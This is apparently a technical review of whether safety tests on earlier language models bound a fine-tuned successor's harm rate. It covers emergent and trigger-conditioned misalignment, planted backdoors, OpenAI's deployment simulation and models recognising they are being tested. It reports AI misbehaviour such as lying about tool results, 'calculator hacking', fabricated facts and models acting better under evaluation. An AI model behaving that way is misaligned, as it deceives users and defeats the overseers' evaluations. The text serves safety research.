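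### When harm stays level or falls

Later experiments gave more mixed results. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained five open models on each of five harmless datasets, for tasks such as summarising dialogues and writing database queries, and measured harm on 700 questions. The harm rate stayed level or fell in 14 of the 25 runs. The largest increase was in Mistral 7B, from 11.7% to 21.3%, after it was trained to turn English descriptions into computer commands.

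The two Llama 2 models in this study show that the old bound can fail even when fine-tuning has mild effects. Before fine-tuning, neither model gave a harmful answer to any of the 700 questions, which bounds the harm rate at 0.43%. They still gave none in eight of their ten runs, but the 7B model reached 0.9% after training on dialogue summaries, and the 13B model reached 1.3% after training on computer commands. Each of these datasets left the other Llama model at zero, so a developer could not have predicted which run would exceed the bound from the dataset or the starting model alone.

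Yang and colleagues also mixed harmful question-and-answer pairs into the same datasets. With 1,500 pairs, the harm rate passed 50% in 24 of 25 runs. With 100 pairs, the harm rate depended heavily on the model. It never went above 6.0% for Llama 2 7B, but reached 51.1% for Gemma 2B on one dataset.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer harmful requests after they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safeguards during or after training, which would make this a result about the service and not about fine-tuning alone. Some of the fine-tuned models' answers also contained threats and insults of a kind that the original model had not produced, so a lower overall rate can hide a new kind of harm.

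### The same training run with a different seed

Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices, and developers usually give it little thought. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and on Dolly, repeating each run with five seeds. They tested the fine-tuned models on the 440 harmful requests of SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark that measures how often a model complies.

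Fine-tuning raised the harm rate substantially in all of these cases, but by varying amounts. In one case, a Llama model fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs had a harm rate of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Random sampling of answers explains some of this gap. With 440 requests and a harm rate near 0.78, sampling gives the measured rate a standard deviation of at most 0.02, so five tests of a single model would typically span less than 0.05. The rest of the gap probably comes from training, although the researchers picked out this case because its gap was the largest.

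Results also varied across five tests of the same model, more so for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased average harm in the Llama models but made no clear difference in the Mistral ones.

A harm rate describes one set of model weights, not the training procedure that produced them. If a developer tests a fine-tuned model, then trains it again from the same starting point with a new seed, the result is a different model with its own harm rate. Suppose the developer has tested five such models and is about to train a sixth. If the seeds are interchangeable, the sixth has a 1 in 6 chance of scoring worse than all the others. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would have to train and test 19 models first.

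To find the cause of the damage, Fraser and colleagues also replaced the original answers in Alpaca and Dolly with answers that Llama-3.2-1B had written itself, and trained the model on those. Harm rose only slightly by the end, and after one pass over Dolly it was lower than before training. This suggests that unfamiliar content causes most of the damage, rather than training itself. The model may still have changed a lot. In the previous section's experiments, training the same model on its own correct answers produced a large KL divergence.

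### Safer on one benchmark and less safe on another

Fraser and colleagues stopped training after a fixed number of passes, whereas a real developer usually keeps the version that does best at the intended task. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tried to match this practice in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained four small models on tasks with checkable answers and selected the most accurate version of each. They tested these versions on 1,840 harmful requests from several benchmarks and used the Llama Guard 3 model to grade the responses.

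| Harm rate | Llama-1B | Llama-8B | Qwen-4B | Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School maths (GSM8k) | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science with reasoning (Science10k) | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science (ARC) | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

The harm rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in five. Most of the increases were a few percentage points or less, far smaller than those Qi and colleagues had found. The two largest, for the Qwen models trained on ARC, probably reflect errors by the grader, Llama Guard. Training on multiple-choice questions had taught these models to answer with a single letter, and they often did so even when someone asked for help with a crime. The researchers examined one such version of Qwen-4B and found that Llama Guard had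 marked many of its meaningless replies as unsafe.

The result also depended on the benchmark. Averaged over several training settings, Llama-8B trained on school maths ended well below its original harm rate on SORRY-Bench, but above it on a set of 500 clearly malicious requests from BeaverTails. Changing the grader could also reverse the conclusion. As Llama-1B was trained for more passes over the Alpaca data, its share of harmful answers fell when measured with Llama Guard, while its compliance rate generally rose when measured with SORRY-Bench's own grader.

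Such disagreements arise because the harm rate is an average over prompts. Suppose fine-tuning lowers harm on one type of request from 10% to 5% and raises it on another from 2% to 6%. If 80% of requests are of the first type, the overall rate falls from 8.4% to 5.2%. If 20% are, it rises from 3.6% to 5.8%. A developer can't say whether fine-tuning made the model safer without specifying the mix of prompts.

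Comparisons between unrelated models show the same dependence. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) ranked 24 models by their average score on nine fixed safety tests, then ranked them again on newly generated harmful prompts. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was −0.016. Two of the nine tests measured offensive language instead of refusals, and leaving them out raised tau to 0.670. If there are no ties, the two rankings still order about one pair of models in six differently at that value. The new prompts came from a procedure that favours hard questions on which models disagree, so they don't represent ordinary use either.

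### Harm far from the training topic

In all of these experiments, the researchers asked for the kind of harm they wanted to detect. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a form of harm that is easier to miss. They trained a model to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws, which the users hadn't asked for and the answers didn't mention. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice.

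Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. They used two comparison datasets to narrow down its cause. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same flawed code, but users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misbehaviour in their tests, so they suggested that the model was learning from the apparent malice of the original answers. Emergent misalignment also affected performance on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, on which the misaligned model was only 47.4% accurate.

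A developer could detect this by asking a few general questions after training. The standard test uses eight open-ended ones, such as how to make money quickly. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that a model can pass this test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. They examined three methods that developers use to prevent emergent misalignment:

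- mixing the bad examples with a larger amount of harmless data
- training on harmless data afterwards
- changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour looks acceptable or requested

For the first method, they wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. A GPT-4o model trained on a mix with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave some when they moved the same questions to a maritime setting. In another test of this method, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was an instruction to answer as a string of Python code, which resembles the format of the insecure examples.

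| Training | Model | Standard questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

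Training on harmless data afterwards worked much better than mixing. The remaining 0.41% is roughly ten misaligned answers out of 2,400, so the estimate is imprecise, but the original GPT-4o gave none under the same conditions.

The teaching dataset in the last row is the one that seemed safe in 2025. When Dubiński and colleagues added similar wording about a class to the test questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o 0.3% of the time.

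The third method also includes inoculation prompting, which adds a fixed instruction to every training example to explain the bad behaviour. The developer leaves the instruction out when releasing the model. In one experiment, the examples were wrong answers to trivia questions, and the instruction described a model that answers trivia incorrectly but is otherwise truthful and helpful. When Dubiński and colleagues put this instruction back in, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of the general questions if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. With GPT-4.1's own answers, the exact instruction still had an effect, but rewordings no longer did. Training on the model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

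A cue can work without mentioning anything bad. In another experiment, the training data gave the model a Hitler persona, and the added instruction told it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the trained models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but did so almost every time with it. Some also claimed to be Hitler when Dubiński and colleagues told them never to adopt an unexpected character, apparently because the wording was similar.

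These are small experiments with artificial datasets, and the methods did lower misalignment, often even when a cue was present. Dubiński and colleagues recommend them with that limit in mind. They also knew what was in the training data, which helped them guess the cues. A developer whose data contain a few bad examples that nobody noticed would not have that information. Qi and colleagues showed that someone who controls the training data can also plant a trigger, so that the model behaves well in a safety test but harmfully whenever the trigger appears.

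### Why tests without the trigger can't bound this harm

Let t be the share of prompts in everyday use that contain a trigger. Write H₀ for the harm rate on the other prompts and H₁ for the harm rate on prompts with the trigger. The overall harm rate is

H = (1 − t) H₀ + t H₁

A test set with no triggers provides information only about H₀. Two successors could behave identically on every prompt without the trigger, but when the trigger appears, one could always be harmless and the other always harmful. The test results can't distinguish them, so a valid upper bound has to allow for the harmful one, for which H₁ is 1.

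The KL divergence, the density ratios and the uncovered mass don't help if the developer calculates them on trigger-free prompts, because they are also the same for both successors.

Without further assumptions, the best possible bound is therefore

H ≤ H₀ + t

Suppose 10,000 clean answers bound H₀ at 0.0003, and 1% of prompts in use ask for a Python string (t = 0.01). The bound on the overall harm rate is then 0.0103. If the model responds to those prompts as GPT-4o did after training on 20% insecure code, they add 0.0022 to the harm rate, about seven times the bound on H₀. To calculate the overall bound, the developer must know t, and therefore what the trigger is.

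A random sample of prompts from everyday use would include triggers at their natural frequency. If 1% of prompts contained the Python instruction, a sample of 10,000 would have about 100 of them, and the successor would give about 22 misaligned answers. If only one prompt in 100,000 contained a trigger, the sample would have a 90% chance of missing it. The bound on the average would still hold, since the trigger could add at most 0.00001 to the harm rate. But the bound would not apply to a programmer whose every request contained the trigger, and it would fail if such requests became common after the test.

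### The EU provision for "similarly safe or safer" models

European regulation allows some reliance on an earlier model's assessment. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes how to meet them. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission calls the code voluntary and confirms that companies can use it to demonstrate compliance. The code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than another model. A fine-tuned successor could well fit that description.

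The most important of these duties is to have outside evaluators test the model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip this if it shows that the model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply with the code. The criteria include "comparable performance on benchmarks". The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a plain-language summary by a non-profit, adds that companies don't have to publish summaries of their safety framework and risk report for such models. It also mentions a related exception to the duty to give outside evaluators free access after release.

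A benchmark comparison avoids one of the main problems with old data because the new model writes its own answers. However, it works only if the benchmark contains the kinds of prompt on which the two models differ. This condition failed for the GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, which scored about as well as the original on TruthfulQA and gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. The school-maths version of Llama-8B would count as safer than its original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on the BeaverTails requests.

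Two models with equal scores can also have different harm rates if the benchmark is too small to detect the difference. Both could give harmless answers to all 440 SORRY-Bench requests even if one has a harm rate of zero and the other 0.6%. And the exemption removes the outside evaluators, who may be the most likely to try prompts the company hasn't thought of.

However, the code uses this comparison to decide how much scrutiny a model needs, not to certify a numerical harm rate. It covers large-scale risks, which companies may estimate in words instead of numbers. Its commitments, as briefly stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, also require companies to identify risks, evaluate the model, send a risk report to the EU's AI Office before release and keep the report up to date. These short statements contain no exception for similarly safe models, although the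 detailed measures may qualify them. By contrast, the cybersecurity commitment explicitly exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

According to the overview, evaluations should include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and the limits on acceptable risk should leave a margin for what testing misses. Companies also have to reassess the model if the reasons for considering it safe no longer hold. After release, they must monitor how it behaves and report serious incidents, within two days if critical infrastructure is affected. Monitoring can detect harm that a benchmark has no prompts for, because real users supply those prompts, but by then some of them will have received harmful answers.

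## Does rerunning old prompts on the new model solve the problem?

Before releasing a new model, a developer can have it write new answers to real users' messages from the millions of conversations its predecessor has already had. The density ratio between old and new answers then no longer matters, however far fine-tuning has moved the model. It still matters whether the stored prompts and conversation openings resemble those the new model will receive after release.

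### What fresh answers leave open

Let s be everything the successor sees before it writes, including the user's messages, any earlier assistant turns and any tool output. Let g(s) be the probability that its next response is harmful. If D₀(s) is the frequency of s in the old traffic and D₁(s) its frequency in the successor's own traffic, then

rerun rate = Σ D₀(s) g(s)

harm rate after release = Σ D₁(s) g(s)

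The same g appears in both lines because the same model writes the responses. The two rates can therefore differ by at most the total variation distance between D₀ and D₁. The uncovered-mass bound also carries over, with openings in place of answers:

harm rate after release ≤ C × rerun rate + U(C)

Here U(C) is the share of the successor's future traffic from openings that become more than C times as common as before. Suppose 10,000 fresh answers are all harmless, so the rerun rate is below 0.0003. After release, 1% of conversations use a new tool that is absent from the old traffic, and no other opening becomes more than twice as common. With C = 2, the bound is 0.0106, and almost all of it comes from that 1%.

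A developer can measure the uncovered mass for answers by sampling from the successor, but measuring it for openings would require sampling from the successor's users, and the successor has no users before release. The size of the gap is therefore an empirical question, and OpenAI has published the most detailed attempt to answer it.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It has four steps:

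1. Have the candidate model continue randomly chosen openings from recent conversations, in an environment that resembles the real product.
2. Search its responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
3. Fix a grading prompt for each known kind, and use its frequency in the simulated responses as the forecast.
4. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

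They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. All were the "Thinking" versions, which reason in text before answering. About 700,000 of the conversations came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 from each of the others. The sample left out business accounts, programmers' use of the models through the API, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts don't cover harm in any of those cases.

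For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern content or conduct such as hate, help with violence, and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results. One of these, calculator hacking, is using the web browser as a calculator and presenting this as a search.

They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each behaviour would be as common as in the previous model.

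### Forecasting which harms will rise

Deployment simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across the three model changes, 13 rates in the categories that Challenging Prompts also covers rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 and Challenging Prompts for 7, about as many as random guessing would. The simulation's one error was predicting a fall in sexual content for GPT-5.2, where the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 responses. With smaller changes included, the simulation got 20 of 27 right and Challenging Prompts got 16.

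Three of the six failures of Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any prompt in that category, so the test predicted no change each time. The real rate rose about 18-fold, fell by more than half, then rose more than fivefold. A fixed set of difficult prompts can therefore miss large changes in the rate of harm in ordinary use, even when the new model answers every prompt again. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra still reports results on prompts of this kind, describing safer responses to challenging requests from production and from human attackers. Those results are useful evidence about difficult cases but a weaker guide to how often harm occurs in everyday use.

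The forecast rates also tracked the real ones closely across 60 combinations of category and model, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the rates ranged from about one to several hundred per 100,000, so a method that distinguishes common behaviours from rare ones will score well. Multiplying every forecast by ten would leave the correlation unchanged. The typical error is more informative, and OpenAI reports it as a median factor of 1.5. At that error, a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15.

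### Assuming that nothing has changed

For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than assuming each rate would stay the same in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measured how improbable each forecast made the observed number of cases, so large errors on common behaviours counted most. The table shows seven of the categories.

| Cases per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.4 after release | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.2's rate |
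|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 10.6 | 12.6 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools, which the old rate did not. It was no better than the old rate on calculator hacking or on fabricated facts, where it predicted that the rate would halve but the rate rose.

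Old rates predicted well because many behaviours barely changed. The simulation had a smaller error than the old rate in only 3 of the 9 categories where the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but in 8 of the 11 where it changed by more. The main reason to rerun the prompts is that a developer doesn't know before release which rates have changed more.

The result gives some support for using an old rate as a best guess for a similar model from the same developer, but none for using it as a ceiling. Thirteen of the 20 rates were higher for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5.2, some only slightly and one more than fivefold. The simulation was no safer as a ceiling, since it underestimated 12 of the 20 rates.

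Adding a margin for sampling error wouldn't have fixed this. If the forecast for calculator hacking came from about 200,000 conversations, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 means about three cases, and the 95% upper bound is 3.9 per 100,000. The real rate was nine times that. The bound applied only to responses in the simulation, which differed from the real deployment.

The weight the forecasts should get also depends on when they were made. Williams and colleagues publicly registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made their method look worse. None of the three versions showed a statistically significant advantage over the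 old rates. The advantage over Challenging Prompts was not significant in the first version, and the researchers say the final result (p = 0.047) should not count as confirmation.

OpenAI also measured its own models with its own graders, on conversations that outsiders can't see. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real responses. If it misses half the cases of some behaviour in both, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate. For dishonest behaviour, the graders also relied on the model's written reasoning, which may not always reveal what the model is doing.

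### New kinds of misbehaviour

Graders count only the behaviours described to them, so the automated search for new ones matters as much as the forecasts. OpenAI found only one new form of misalignment in its ChatGPT traffic over the period, calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. The automated search later found it in a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment. The earlier model's conversations had not contained it, which is good evidence that new answers to old prompts can expose a harm missing from the recorded conversations. But the test covered one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

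The search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues infer that any new kind occurs in at most about 2.9 per 100,000 conversations. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain 20 cases on average, and the chance of seeing fewer than ten would be 0.5%. They allow for up to ten new kinds, which raises the total chance of error to 5%. The limit also assumes that the search never misses a behaviour that occurs at least ten times, and the calculator-hacking result is the only direct evidence for that.

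A simulation of a million conversations would probably miss rarer failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in it. The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for that afterwards, but they did not try this in the study.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue openings from its own conversations, which they could do only after its release. With r(X→Y) for the rate when model X continues Y's conversations and r(X) for its rate after release, the forecast error splits into two factors:

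r(X) / r(X→Y) = [r(X) / r(X→X)] × [r(X→X) / r(X→Y)]

The first factor compares real responses with simulated ones on the same kind of traffic, so it measures how faithfully the simulation reproduces the product. The second keeps the model and the simulation fixed and changes the source of the openings, so it measures prefix shift, the effect of using another model's conversations. The two can partly cancel. If the simulation halves a rate and the old openings triple it, the forecast is too high by a factor of only 1.5.

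The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main reason was that they sampled responses with different software from the real product's, a problem they say they have since fixed. With a perfect environment, the largest error across the 20 categories would have been a factor of about 2.5.

That is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse prompts. If a developer could rely on the factor never exceeding 2.5, then 10,000 fresh answers with no harmful ones would bound the harm rate after release at 7.5 in 10,000 instead of 3. But 2.5 is only the largest value observed when one OpenAI model replaced another with similar usage, and the next shift could be larger. Williams and colleagues name new applications, new tools, world events and seasonal changes as possible causes, and warn against assuming that the method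 would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

Usage also changes while a model is deployed. In the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week within one deployment than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also changed its system prompts during this time, so changes in usage may not be the only cause. The researchers conclude that the most recent conversations probably give better forecasts than conversations from the longer periods they had used.

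### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, but they can download WildChat, a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

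An average error of a factor of 2.44 is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but individual errors can be much larger. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate 95% of the time, so with a forecast of 10 per 100,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65.

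The errors were concentrated where usage had changed most. Six categories are closely tied to agents and tools, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, and their errors were about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. WildChat contains little of this kind of use. In the sample, about two thirds of conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

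Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the increase was not statistically significant.

WildChat may be more useful for comparing models than for estimating rates. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 of its prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for probing models with invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. They can't say whether WildChat detects a tendency towards serious misbehaviour or whether Petri's scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. They also note that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models.

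### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

When the successor answers the old prompts, it may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would with users. In the notation above, g(s) would then differ before and after release, and even complete prompt coverage would not correct for this. Outputs recorded from real use do not have this weakness.

Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real or a test. They also searched the written reasoning for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, and for any reasoning about oversight, which they call metagaming. The last column covers six groups of conventional tests, from coding problems to scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming.

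| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

By all three measures, simulated conversations looked much more like real ones than the conventional tests did. The rates were slightly lower in simulation than in real use. One possible reason, according to a reply in the forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, is that models tend to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens less often in simulation.

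In this experiment, however, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. A successor has to continue conversations in which another model wrote the assistant's turns, and it might detect that those turns differ from what it would write. The experiment doesn't measure that effect.

The problem has grown with newer models. According to the news site Transformer, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra before release and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way. Apollo used conventional tests, so its finding makes realistic openings more valuable. It also means that a result from GPT-5.2 may not hold for later models.

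### Conversations the successor would have steered elsewhere

Stored openings can greatly distort the measured harm rate because they lack the follow-up questions that only the successor's answers would prompt. Suppose the earlier model complies with a risky request 1% of the time and the successor complies 20% of the time. After a refusal, the rest of the conversation is harmless. After compliance, the user asks for details, and the successor gives a harmful reply half the time. Only 1% of the stored openings that reach the second turn contain compliance, so a developer who reruns them will measure a harm rate of 0.5% at that turn. In the successor's own conversations, the rate is 10%. This factor of 20 is the density ratio of the first answer, and generating new answers at the second turn doesn't correct for it. If the earlier model had always refused, the developer would find no harm at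 the second turn, however many responses they sampled.

Rerunning the first turn would reveal the higher compliance, but the developer would need simulated users to see how it affects the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments. This result fits with the small prefix shift between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but it may not hold after fine-tuning that makes a model comply much more often, as in the experiments of the previous section.

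The measured rate is also per response. If 1 in 10,000 responses is harmful, a conversation of 20 responses has up to a 0.2% chance of containing a harmful one.

### Agents and simulated tools

This problem is worse for agents, because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each one may change files or other systems that later calls depend on. The developer can't easily restore the exact state of those systems, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

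OpenAI's solution is to have another language model write the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. They gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

- the original task record, so that an identical command gets an identical result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can run commands safely
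- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated continuations and asked which was real. Without the extra help, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 continued its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use, though OpenAI says they were only just within the margin of error.

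These checks don't settle the case that matters most for a successor, in which the new agent takes a substantially different path from the old one. Williams and colleagues say that the original record helps the simulator less in that case. The same model also wrote the tool responses and judged their realism, so it could overlook its own mistakes. The simulation forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper has no real-world rates for GPT-5.5 to test this against.

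### Learning the environment from old records

Another approach avoids both live tools and copies of past systems. The developer trains a world model, a program that predicts how an environment responds to actions, on records of the earlier agent. The new agent then acts inside that model. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, propose a version called ADWM for language-model agents. It works as follows:

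1. Start from an observation in the records, such as a web page, compressed into 64 numbers.
2. Translate those numbers into a form that the new agent can read, and let it choose an action.
3. Generate the next observation by starting with random noise and removing it in 50 small steps, guided by the history and the action.
4. Predict the reward and whether the task has ended, and repeat for up to 30 actions.
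5. Average the results over at least 32 simulated tasks.

Producing the whole observation at once prevents one wrong word from distorting the rest of a page, but mistakes can still carry over from one action to the next. If 2% of steps contain a serious error, 45% of 30-step tasks will contain at least one.

Liu and colleagues tested ADWM on four benchmarks covering question answering by search, text-based science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. They made weaker versions of each new agent by replacing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its actions with random ones. They then scored each method's ranking of the versions with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the correct order and −1 for the reverse. ADWM averaged 0.82 over six comparisons and was the only method with a positive score in all of them. Ordinary importance sampling averaged −0.61, and a doubly robust estimator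 −0.15. The density ratios between old and new agents spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, which is far too wide a range for weighting the records to work.

Five of the six comparisons ranked only five versions of one agent, so the scores are uncertain. For one household agent, the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. The weighted methods were also at a disadvantage because the earlier agents always chose their most likely output. This often makes the true ratios infinite, so Liu and colleagues had to substitute approximate ones.

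The estimates of absolute performance were far off. On the question-answering benchmark, the unmodified agent's true score was 0.165, but the estimate was 0.508. On household tasks, another agent's true success rate fell from 25% to zero as random actions replaced its own, while the estimate stayed between 77% and 79%. Liu and colleagues had counted successful records five times in training because successes were rare, which may explain part of the overestimate. Ranking agents correctly is not enough to bound harm, because a bound needs an accurate absolute rate.

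ADWM's derivation also has a flaw. The method adjusts each simulated observation towards futures in which the new agent's actions are likely, but given the same history and the same click, the next web page doesn't depend on which agent clicked. The adjustment comes from multiplying the probability of each recorded task by the new agent's action probabilities without dividing by the old agent's. An appendix claims that this gives the new agent's true distribution if the world model is perfect, but the proof drops the old agent's probabilities partway through. Suppose the old agent chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the new agent chooses each with probability 0.5. Multiplying gives 0.45 and 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1, the old agent's probabilities. The adjustment did improve the rankings in practice, and removing it lowered the correlation on the shopping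 benchmark from 0.90 to 0.30.

Even without this flaw, the method would depend on how well the records cover the new agent's behaviour. The world model is trained only on what happened to the earlier agents, so it has no basis for predicting the result of a command that none of them ran. Liu and colleagues did not test agents whose behaviour lies entirely outside the records, and they give no bound on the total error. A developer also could not judge the accuracy from held-out records, since lower prediction error on them did not consistently go with better estimates of performance. Liu and colleagues suggest using ADWM to rank agents, then running only the best or the hardest to separate in the real environment.

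## Can test data be collected so that it covers later models?

The previous sections used data from whatever an earlier model or agent happened to do. A developer who expects to fine-tune a model could instead plan the dataset, choosing outputs to cover several possible successors. How well this can work depends on how much those successors' outputs overlap.

### The best dataset for a set of models

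Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define the coverability of a set of policies as the smallest concentrability coefficient that any data distribution can achieve for all of them. They prove that it equals a sum over situations and actions. For a set Π of language models answering one prompt x, the sum is

C_cov = Σᵧ max over π in Π of π(y | x)

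Suppose a data distribution μ keeps every model's density ratio at or below C. Then Cμ(y) is at least the highest probability that any of the models gives to y. Since μ sums to 1, summing over all answers gives C ≥ C_cov, where C_cov is the sum of these highest probabilities. A dataset that contains each answer in proportion to its highest probability achieves C = C_cov, the smallest possible bound.

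In the three-answer example, the highest probabilities that either model gives the answers are 0.90, 0.19 and 0.01, which add up to a coverability of 1.10. The earlier model's outputs gave a ratio of 100 because they contained the harmful answer only once in 10,000. The ideal dataset would contain it about once in 110.

Nobody can calculate the ideal proportions for real text, because the sum runs over every possible answer. Pooling answers from several models avoids the calculation. If a dataset draws equally from K models, its distribution is the average of theirs, which is at least π(y | x)/K for every model π in the pool. The density ratio therefore never exceeds K for any of these models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that importance sampling works with mixtures of this kind, a technique called umbrella sampling.

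Suppose ten models each contribute 1,000 outputs, and none of the outputs is harmful. The average harm rate of the ten models is then below 0.0003, so no single model's rate can exceed 0.003. A model's own 1,000 harmless outputs would give the same bound. Pooling helps when the models resemble each other. If a model is at most 1.5 times as likely as the pool to produce any given output, its bound falls to 0.00045.

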